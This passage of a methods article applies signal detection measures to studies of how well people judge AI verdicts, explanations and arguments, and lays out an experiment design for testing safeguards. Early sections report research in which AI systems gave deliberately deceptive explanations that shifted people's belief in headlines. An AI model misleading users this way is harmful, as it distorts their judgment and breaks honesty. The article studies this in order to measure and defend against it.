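| Verdict only | 3.97 | 2.89 | 0.96 | −0.38 |
| Verdict and explanation | 4.08 | 3.14 | 0.83 | −0.54 |

(The last two columns use the regression's residual standard deviation of 1.13 and treat the middle of the scale as the cut-off.)

Explanations raised agreement with the AI's correct verdicts by 0.11 points and with its incorrect verdicts by 0.25 points. People became more willing to agree with the AI and, if anything, slightly worse at telling when it was right. The fall in d′ may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement explanations are meant to bring.

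Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because the deceptive ones changed people's ratings more. For true headlines, the average change was 0.94 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.54 after an honest one. For false headlines, it was 0.68 after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. Some of this difference probably comes from the limits of the rating scale, since someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true has little room to move when the AI agrees and plenty of room when it disagrees. In the final ratings, people still agreed with honest explanations far more than with deceptive ones.

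Much of that discernment seems to come from what people already knew. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also describes 610 people who judged trivia, such as whether the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators. There the derived d′ is 0.19 for verdicts alone and 0.16 for verdicts with explanations, and c is about −0.5 for both. People tended to agree with the AI and could barely tell when it was wrong. If they had been finding faults in the explanations, they should have done better with explanations than without.

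Trust in AI didn't help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones either. Among people who saw verdicts about headlines without explanations, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation above average agreed about 0.07 points more with right verdicts and about 0.22 points more with wrong ones. The researchers measured trust after the task, though, so people may have trusted the system more because its wrong verdicts had convinced them.

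### Whether people notice a bad inference

Danry and colleagues also labelled each explanation by whether it was a logically valid argument for the verdict, because a correct verdict can come with a bad reason. One honest explanation in the experiment gave Barack Obama's 2009 Nobel Peace Prize as the reason Anthony Fauci had not won the prize. The verdict is correct, but the prize is awarded nearly every year, so Obama's award does not rule out a later one for Fauci.

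In one study, deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when they were invalid (coefficient −0.35), but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. The researchers see this as a reason to teach people logic.

The effect is much smaller when validity is the standard for all the explanations. Agreement with the AI, averaged over true and false headlines and right and wrong verdicts, was 3.54 for valid explanations and 3.46 for invalid ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.07. The same people had a d′ of 0.83 when the standard was whether the AI's verdict was right. An experimenter could therefore report that people told good AI explanations from bad ones fairly well or hardly at all, depending on the standard.

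The figure of 0.07 may be somewhat too low. Danry and colleagues write that this analysis covered only the ratings with explanations, but their table lists 11,780 ratings, the total for both groups. If half of the ratings came from people who never saw an explanation, the effect of validity among the others would be about twice as large. Even then, d′ would be only about 0.14.

The result for false headlines also rests on few items. The published list has 11 false headlines, and the researchers labelled the deceptive explanations of four of them as valid and seven as invalid. Those seven headlines include "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO" and one in which the Biden administration begs Donald Trump for nuclear codes, and people may have rejected them because the stories were absurd. One of the four "valid" explanations is also doubtful, because it supports the headline that Elon Musk had offered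 to buy and then delete Facebook by stating that he had offered to buy it, without mentioning the deletion. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that ordinary readers notice an invalid inference.

### The same comments under five labels

Online comments come closer to ordinary arguments. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma, a slippery slope or an appeal to tradition. The articles covered fairly neutral subjects, and each appeared with a fallacious comment for some participants and a sound one for others. Participants rated how logically accurate each comment was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely").

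The researchers told one group that a human had written all the comments, a second that an AI had, a third that a human had with AI assistance, and a fourth that an AI had with human assistance. They told the fifth group nothing about the author. People had actually written all the comments with AI help, so the experiment tests the effect of the label and does not compare human arguments with AI arguments.

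Sound comments received nearly the same rating under every label. Fallacious comments did much better when readers thought that a human was chiefly responsible.

| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Lowest possible d′ | Rough d′ | Rough c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 0.96 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 0.82 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 0.83 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
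| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.31 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.26 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The last three columns are derived. The gap between the two mean ratings is a difference score, so it is the sum of H − F over the scale's four cut-offs. H − F is at most 2Φ(d′/2) − 1, so the gap cannot be more than four times this amount, which gives

d′ ≥ 2z(½ + gap/8)

With no label, the gap is 1.47, and d′ must be at least 0.96 if the rating distributions are normal and equally wide. The rough values instead come from dividing each gap by 1.43, the standard deviation of single ratings implied by the published test statistics, and using a rating of 3 as the cut-off.

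Labeling AI-written comments would not give a website a useful safeguard compared with using no label. Readers rated fallacious comments higher with the AI label than with no label, though the difference was not significant. The AI label does much better when compared with the human label, with a d′ about three times as high and equally good ratings for sound comments. This is because the human label made readers less critical of fallacious comments, while the AI label left them about as critical as they were with no label.

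A more lenient cut-off alone would not produce this pattern, because readers would also have rated sound comments higher. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people examined comments less carefully when they trusted the author. The groups that saw the two human-led labels took about 25 minutes, compared with 28 for the others. A reader who stops looking for flaws will accept more fallacies but rate sound comments as before, because sound comments have no flaws to find.

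The mean ratings give a lower bound on how often people noticed the fallacies, assuming that readers who missed a fallacy rated the comment like a sound one. Because the lowest possible rating is 1, the share noticed must be at least 1.47 / 2.87, or 51%, with no label and at least 0.42 / 2.77, or 15%, under the human label. The true shares are higher if people rated some comments above 1 despite spotting their flaws.

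The mean ratings are also consistent with another explanation, that the human label made people avoid low ratings, perhaps out of politeness to a real person, without affecting their judgment. Suppose that readers who saw the human label had a d′ of 1, the same as the group with no label, but gave almost every comment a 3 or a 4. Only the cut-off between 3 and 4 would then matter. If 77% of sound comments passed it, 40% of fallacious ones would, and the mean ratings would be 3.77 and 3.40. The published ratings are 3.77 and 3.35. Ratings this compressed are unlikely, because the standard deviation across all groups was so large, but some compression could explain part of the difference.

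Nahar and colleagues have published their data, so an ROC analysis could show whether the human label made people miss fallacies or only changed how they used the scale. If it only changed how they used the scale, the points for all five groups would lie on one curve. If it made them miss fallacies, the curve for the human label would lie closer to the diagonal. The curve's shape would also help, because if people notice some fallacies and miss others, their ratings should vary more for fallacious comments than for sound ones. The analysis would need an AUC for each participant, because people in the same group may use the scale very differently.

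Participants had also read a short introduction to faulty reasoning, and half of the comments they saw were fallacious. Both probably made them more alert than people reading comments at home. Participants were no less confident when they were wrong. When comments were labeled as human, participants' confidence was 3.79 out of 5 for fallacious comments and 3.78 for sound ones.

The researchers gave the same comments to three language models, whose ratings hardly changed with the label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fallacious comments lowest, at 2.19 on average, compared with 2.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.68 for GPT-5.2. But Claude also rated the sound comments only 2.85, compared with 3.59 for Gemini, and its gap between sound and fallacious comments was the smallest of the three, at 0.66. A test with only fallacious comments would have made Claude look like the best judge. Human readers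 who saw no label had a larger gap than any of these models.

### Prompts that make people think first

An interface can also make people think before they accept an AI's work, using an interruption called a *cognitive forcing function*. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice and found that it reduced over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's suggestion when it is wrong. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), people found the most effective versions frustrating. Over-reliance is the same as the false-alarm rate, so this reduction doesn't show whether people also rejected more good suggestions.

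In 2023, Danry and colleagues tested an AI system that turned the information behind its verdict into a question and left the user to draw the conclusion. According to their later summary, people who got these questions were better at telling logically flawed statements from sound ones than people who got no feedback, and better than people who got ordinary explanations from a system that was always right. Anyone who simply believed the always-right system would have made no mistakes, so the benefit must have come from the extra thought or from people's reluctance to take the AI's word for it. Danry and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could also ask misleading questions.

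Ghosh and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a study of AI plans, the lists of steps that an AI system proposes before it carries out a request. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and finished drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. The other two plans had no planted errors.

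After a first look, most participants had to answer a prompt before giving their final verdict. The *assumptions* prompt asked what the AI had taken for granted in one of its steps. The *what-if* prompt asked people to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed. The researchers then read each person's written feedback. They counted accepting a flawed plan as over-reliance and rejecting a flawless one as under-reliance, which makes the under-reliance rate 1 − H. They plotted the rates, which ranked as follows:

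| Version | Over-reliance (F) | Under-reliance (1 − H) |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | in between | highest |
| Assumptions | lowest | lowest |
| What-if | highest | second highest |
| Both prompts | in between | second lowest |

People who saw the assumptions prompt accepted more good plans and fewer bad ones than people who saw no prompt, so their d′ was higher, wherever their cut-off lay. People who saw the what-if prompt accepted more of both, so their c was lower, meaning they were more lenient. They also gave accurate feedback less often than people without a prompt. The what-if question was meant to make people more critical but may have reassured them, perhaps because working out why a step matters makes it easier to believe that the step belongs in the plan.

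Most of these differences could be due to chance. The only significant difference in over-reliance was between the assumptions and what-if prompts, and the published test statistic implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. None of the prompts differed significantly from having no prompt on either kind of error. The test also treated each person's three verdicts on flawed plans as if they came from three different people, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

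Ghosh and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that allowed for repeated answers from the same person, but it seems to contradict the first. The assumptions prompt had the highest accuracy in the raw figures, yet in the second analysis it was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). Other results are reversed as well. People were less accurate on the tasks with planted errors in the raw figures, but those tasks have higher odds of accuracy in the model. People who scored high on open-minded thinking also have lower odds. Most likely, the model predicts mistakes and someone labelled its outcome the wrong way round. The prompt would then have cut the odds of a wrong verdict by about 55% (p = 0.002), which would be good evidence that a safeguard improved discernment. If the label is correct, the prompt made people worse at the task. Checking the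 data could settle this quickly. Until then, the experiment shows only that the assumptions prompt is worth testing again.

The hit rate also rests on little evidence, since each person saw only two flawless plans. One was for a warm-up task, a 45-word library notice that few people would have reason to reject.

Participants' opinions of the prompts were a poor guide to how well the prompts worked. They rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance. The assumptions prompt alone required less mental effort than the combination.

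### Accepting advice after disagreeing with it

People often decide whether to follow an AI's advice after forming their own view. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets and found that people who disagreed with the AI could barely tell right advice from wrong and mostly kept their first answer. The researchers propose a remedy that doesn't require people to judge the advice.

In a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. Researchers simulated the procedure with answers that people in ten datasets had given without AI help. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

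Tie-breakers can be scored like people who receive advice, by counting each answer that matches the AI's as an acceptance. They sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of the cases where it was wrong.

| Who settles the disagreement | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| A second person, who has not seen it | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.48 | −0.31 |

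The two values of d′ are almost the same, so nearly all of the gain comes from c. The second person has no first answer to defend and sides with the AI much more often, which helps because the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. By these averages, the second person decides about 62% of the disagreements correctly, compared with 52% for the first. Always siding with the AI would also give about 62%.

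A change that shifts c toward accepting AI advice should help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong. Berger and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary AI advice, their procedure made people 10.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The procedure improved accuracy overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The two effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 53% of the time. Below that, people would do better with ordinary advice, which they are less inclined to follow.

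The procedure usually kept its advantage when the AI explained its advice. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 versions with explanations. The procedure did better than explained advice in 11 of these, about the same in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time and made poor tie-breakers. For expert dermatologists, explained advice was no better than plain advice. This fits the results for headlines, where explanations made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at telling when it was right.

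Independent judgment requires a second person to break ties in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It also suits diagnoses better than arguments. A doctor and an AI system can each judge the same mole without seeing the other's reasons, and their verdicts are no worse for it. But people often read an argument to find considerations they had not thought of, and a tie-breaker who never sees the AI's argument cannot learn from it. Having people write down their own view before they read the argument and judge its reasons would partly solve this, but they might then defend their first answer as stubbornly as the people in these datasets did.

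## Designing a test that can tell better judgment from more rejection

Suppose researchers want to know whether safeguard B, which lists an argument's premises, makes people better judges of a chatbot's philosophical arguments. Readers can't look up whether the conclusions are true, so they have only the reasons to go on. One experiment can answer the question if it includes sound and unsound arguments, gives both groups the same test, and has enough readers and arguments.

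### The experiment step by step

A chatbot writes 100 sound arguments, and the researchers make an unsound version of each by breaking one step. One of the sound arguments might be:

> People disagree about how old the Great Pyramid is, yet that question has a right answer. Disagreement alone therefore does not prove that a question has no right answer. So disagreement about morality does not prove that moral questions have no right answers.

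The unsound version opens with "People disagree about which ice cream tastes best, and that question has no right answer" and keeps the rest. The new example does not support the second sentence. Both versions have the same conclusion, so a reader who judges only the conclusion will give both the same verdict. Experts then rate the arguments without knowing which ones were altered, and the researchers drop any pair in which the experts do not clearly prefer the sound version.

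A few days before the test, readers say how much they agree with each conclusion. A program then picks 20 pairs for each reader, ten with conclusions the reader accepts and ten with conclusions the reader rejects. The reader sees the sound version of five pairs in each group and the unsound version of the other five. No reader sees both versions of an argument, because comparing them would reveal the change.

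Next, the program assigns each reader at random to the safeguard or to a control group. Control readers see a panel of the same size that repeats the argument's text. Without this panel, a gain might come from the extra time safeguard readers spend on each argument rather than from the list of premises.

For each argument, readers answer yes or no to the question "Do these reasons support the conclusion?" and then say whether they are guessing, fairly sure or certain. The question asks about the reasons, not the conclusion, because it has to match the standard used to label the arguments. Asking for yes or no first means that no answers have to be discarded for falling at the midpoint of a scale. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the plan for a meta-analysis, has to discard such answers when it converts ratings to yes or no. The confidence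 answers can still be used to plot an ROC curve and to check whether the sound and unsound distributions are equally wide. Readers get no feedback, because feedback would itself teach them to judge arguments.

A week later, both groups judge 20 arguments from pairs they have not seen, without the safeguard. This second test shows whether the safeguard taught readers anything. They may rely on a list of premises while they have it and judge no better, or even worse, once it is gone.

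### Why both groups need the same mix

Every reader in both groups should see ten sound and ten unsound arguments. H and F are separate rates for the two kinds, so a different mix would not change them directly, but it can change how readers judge. If the safeguard group saw 15 unsound arguments and five sound ones, its readers would probably become stricter, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the rise in c to the safeguard.

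Unequal numbers of items can distort a comparison of d′ even if readers do not react to them. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, showed that the average estimate of d′ depends on the number of items. He simulated 5,000 experiments in which two groups of 20 people had the same true d′ of 2.56. One group judged 20 items of each kind and the other judged 80 of each. A standard test found the group with fewer items significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

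Telling readers what share of the arguments are sound should change c but not d′. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a reader with a d′ of 0.84 should set c about 3.3 higher (ln 16 / 0.84) when told that 20% of the arguments are sound than when told that 80% are. People usually change c by much less. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested language models in a similar way, telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of a set of texts were AI-written before they judged each one. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, adjusted less than an ideal judge would, and most of the fully trained models adjusted more.

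Readers in the main experiment should not be told what share of the arguments are sound. If they knew that exactly ten of the 20 were sound, they could aim to accept exactly ten, which would push c towards 0 in both groups and hide any extra strictness. It would still be useful to add a second safeguard group and a second control group and tell both that "about half" of the arguments are sound. A safeguard may make people stricter by suggesting that most AI arguments are bad. If so, it should raise c less among readers who have been told the share.

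### Readers who accept everything or nothing

With only ten arguments of each kind, some readers will accept all ten sound ones, and z(1) is infinite. Researchers can replace rates of 0 and 1 with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), or they can add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of arguments, for every reader and both kinds of argument. With the second method, ten out of ten becomes 10.5/11, or 0.95, and none out of ten becomes 0.5/11, or 0.05, so no reader's d′ can exceed 3.38.

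*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two rules in simulations. The second was usually less biased. Its average estimate was always too low, while the first rule's could be too high or too low. Both did worst with few items and with people who accepted or rejected nearly everything.

This bias can make a warning seem to improve judgment. Suppose a very lenient reader with a true d′ of 1 accepts 94% of sound arguments and 70% of unsound ones. With ten arguments of each kind, the corrected estimate averages only 0.84. If a warning only makes this reader stricter, moving the cut-off to the midpoint, the average estimate rises to 0.98, an apparent gain of 0.14 in discernment. The bias is much smaller for less extreme readers. For the invented reader, whose true d′ is 0.84, the corrected estimate averages 0.82 without a safeguard.

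### How many readers and how many arguments

One person's d′ is a very rough estimate. Its variance is approximately

Var(d′) = H(1 − H) / [N φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N φ(z(F))²]

where N is the number of arguments of each kind and φ is the height of the normal curve. H(1 − H)/N is the ordinary variance of a proportion, and dividing by φ² converts it to the units of z. When H is 0.80, F is 0.50 and N is 10, the two terms are 0.204 and 0.157. Their sum is 0.361, so the standard error is 0.60. A reader with a true d′ of 0.84 could easily score anywhere from −0.3 to 2.0. Miller's exact calculations agree. For a d′ of 1, they give a standard error of 0.69 with eight items of each kind and 0.50 with 16.

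Averages over groups are far more precise. The number of readers needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × (variance in one group + variance in the other) / gap²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the usual figure for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap with a 5% significance test. To detect the difference between a d′ of 0.84 and safeguard B's 1.37, researchers need about 21 readers per group. A gap of 0.1 takes about 570.

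These figures are too low because they assume that all readers in a group have the same true d′. If true d′ varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.5, each group's variance rises by 0.25, and the two sample sizes rise to about 36 and 960.

A safeguard's effect may also vary between arguments, and adding readers does not solve that problem. A list of premises, for example, may expose a missing premise but not an ambiguous word. Suppose the safeguard's effect on how strong an argument feels has a standard deviation of 0.3 across arguments. If everyone judges the same ten pairs, each with one sound and one unsound argument, the estimated change in d′ has a standard error of at least 0.13, even with a million readers. With a pool of 100 pairs, this minimum drops to about 0.04. On these invented figures, 100 pairs and about 370 readers per group are enough to detect a change of 0.2.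 Detecting a change of 0.1 would take more than 140 pairs, however many people took part.

Research on lie detection shows how much a small set of items can limit precision. In *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) analysed artificial data modelled on a real experiment, in which 106 people judged 40 videos of people lying or telling the truth. Despite the 4,240 judgments, the 95% interval for the average d′ ran from −0.35 to 0.38. Zloteanu and Vuorre attribute this width to differences between the judges, but that would require the judges' d′ values to have a standard deviation of about 1.9. The small number of videos is a more likely cause, because some speakers look honest whatever they say. A standard deviation of 0.6 in how honest the speakers seem would be enough to produce an interval this wide. Matched pairs of arguments reduce this problem because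 the sound and unsound versions share a topic and a style.

### What averaging hides

Pooling everyone's answers into one d′ per group, to avoid noisy individual scores, gives too low a d′ when readers have different cut-offs, as with the syllogisms. A safeguard may create such differences. Suppose every reader has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0, and a warning raises c to 1.5 for half of them while the other half ignore it. The group then accepts 43% of sound and 17% of unsound arguments, and its pooled d′ falls from 1 to 0.78. The warning appears to have damaged people's judgment, although every reader tells the two kinds apart as well as before.

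Averaging over arguments causes a similar distortion. Trippas and colleagues describe one person who judges valid syllogisms, half of them easy (d′ of 3) and half hard (d′ of 1). Pooling the two halves gives a distance between the means of 1.88 instead of 2, and makes valid arguments appear to vary 1.32 times as much as invalid ones, although the spread is the same within the easy, hard and invalid groups. When they left the differences between people and between syllogisms out of their meta-analysis, its estimates of sensitivity fell by a quarter to a third.

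Calculating d′ for each reader and averaging the results avoids the first distortion, but it needs the correction for extreme rates and still ignores differences between arguments.

### One model for both measures

A *probit mixed model* uses every verdict directly. It predicts z of the probability that a reader accepts an argument:

z(P(accept)) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃SG + reader terms + argument terms

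S is ½ for sound arguments and −½ for unsound ones. G is ½ for the safeguard group and −½ for the control group. In either group, z(H) is therefore b₀ + b₂G + ½(b₁ + b₃G), and z(F) is b₀ + b₂G − ½(b₁ + b₃G). Their difference, b₁ + b₃G, is the group's d′, and their average, b₀ + b₂G, is −c. From the control group to the safeguard group, d′ changes by b₃ and c changes by −b₂. The sign of b₂ is reversed because the model predicts acceptance, while a higher c means more rejection.

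The reader terms give each person their own cut-off and d′. The argument terms let arguments differ in how convincing they are and in how much the safeguard affects them. As in the hierarchical model for syllogisms, each estimate draws partly on the others, so a reader who accepted all ten sound arguments gets a high but finite estimate without any correction.

*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* compares several methods on one simulated experiment, in which 200 people judge five true and five false headlines each. The estimated change in d′ is −0.281 from the pooled rates, −0.263 from averaging each person's corrected d′, and −0.285 from a mixed model. In larger simulations, the mixed model slightly underestimated large effects. It also has no terms for individual headlines, so researchers who used the same model for arguments would get intervals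 that are too narrow for conclusions about arguments beyond the ones they tested.

Many programs code variables like S and G as 0 and 1 by default, which makes b₂ the change in z(F) instead of the shift in criterion. That change was the same for safeguards A and B because both cut F from 0.50 to 0.30.

| | A, coded ±½ | B, coded ±½ | A, coded 0/1 | B, coded 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness (b₁) | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
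| Safeguard (b₂) | −0.52 | −0.26 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| Interaction (b₃) | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |

The interaction is the change in d′ under both codings. But a researcher who read b₂ in the last column as the shift in criterion would report that B raised c by 0.52, twice the true amount.

Adding a variable for whether the reader agrees with the conclusion, also coded ±½, shows whether the safeguard makes readers stricter only about conclusions they dislike. If so, c rises more for those conclusions than for others.

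### Showing that d′ has not changed

A non-significant interaction does not show that the safeguard made people stricter but no better at judging arguments. It means only that the data are compatible with no change in sensitivity, and they may also be compatible with a large one. Dong and colleagues report that they shifted the criterion of four language models "without a significant change in sensitivity". This describes the test fairly, but it does not show that sensitivity stayed the same.

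The same problem affects a claim about people. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 786 people worked in small online groups and then said which teammates were AI agents. Their d′ was 0.117 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.257), and the paper concludes that they did no better than chance. But most of that interval is above zero, so the data fit a small ability better than none. The paper also concludes that no minority of participants was good at the task, because individual estimates clustered around zero. But each participant made only two judgments, so the individual estimates are far too noisy to show whether such a minority existed.

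Tests of safeguards are especially prone to this mistake because c can be measured more precisely than d′. Sampling noise gives c half the standard error of d′, because c is half the sum of two z-values and d′ is their full difference. Suppose a safeguard raises both measures by 0.1 in a study with 200 readers per group. Counting only sampling noise, the rise in c will be significant about 91% of the time and the rise in d′ only about 38% of the time. Researchers would often report more rejection and no gain in judgment, although both measures rose by the same amount.

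An equivalence test can show that any change is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest change they would care about, such as 0.2. They then test whether the true change is below 0.2 and whether it is above −0.2. Equivalence is established if both tests succeed at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* uses such a test to show that a reminder of the scientific consensus had a negligible effect on people's motivation to resist persuasion. Establishing equivalence takes more data than detecting a change. The experiment with 100 pairs would need about 430 readers per group to establish equivalence within 0.2.

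The choice of margin needs to be justified. For the invented reader, a rise of 0.1 in d′ with no change in c means about three more correct answers per 200 verdicts, which many people would consider negligible. A rise of 0.2 means between six and seven more.

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the change is negligible, meaning that it falls inside the margin. Zloteanu and Vuorre use a margin of ±0.1 for illustration and stress that it is arbitrary. In their artificial data, there was about a 99% probability that a bogus lesson in lie detection improved discernment and about a 6% probability that its effect was negligible. If the probability of a negligible effect were 50%, the experiment would not have settled whether the effect was negligible.

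### Reading the result

"Flat" in the table means that the interval lies inside the margin, and "up" means that the whole interval is above zero. If neither is true, the experiment needs more readers or more arguments before anyone can draw a conclusion from that measure. A safeguard that lowers d′ makes people worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, whatever happens to c.

When d′ rises, c can also rise without readers rejecting more sound arguments. The hit rate stays the same if c rises by exactly half as much as d′, as with safeguard B, and falls if c rises by more. Researchers should also read the table separately for the second test. If d′ is up while readers have the tool but back at baseline a week later, the tool helped them judge those arguments but did not make them better at judging arguments without it.

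| d′ | c | What readers accept | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | More sound arguments and fewer unsound ones | The safeguard improves judgment. |
| Up | Up | Fewer unsound arguments; also fewer sound ones if c rises by more than half the rise in d′ | The safeguard improves judgment. If H falls, readers also lose some good arguments, and whether that is worth it depends on the base rate and the cost of each error. |
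| Flat | Up | Fewer arguments of both kinds | The safeguard only makes people reject more. That helps if they were too lenient for the arguments they meet, and otherwise does harm. |
| Flat | Flat | About the same as before | The safeguard makes no difference worth having, even if readers say they find it useful. |
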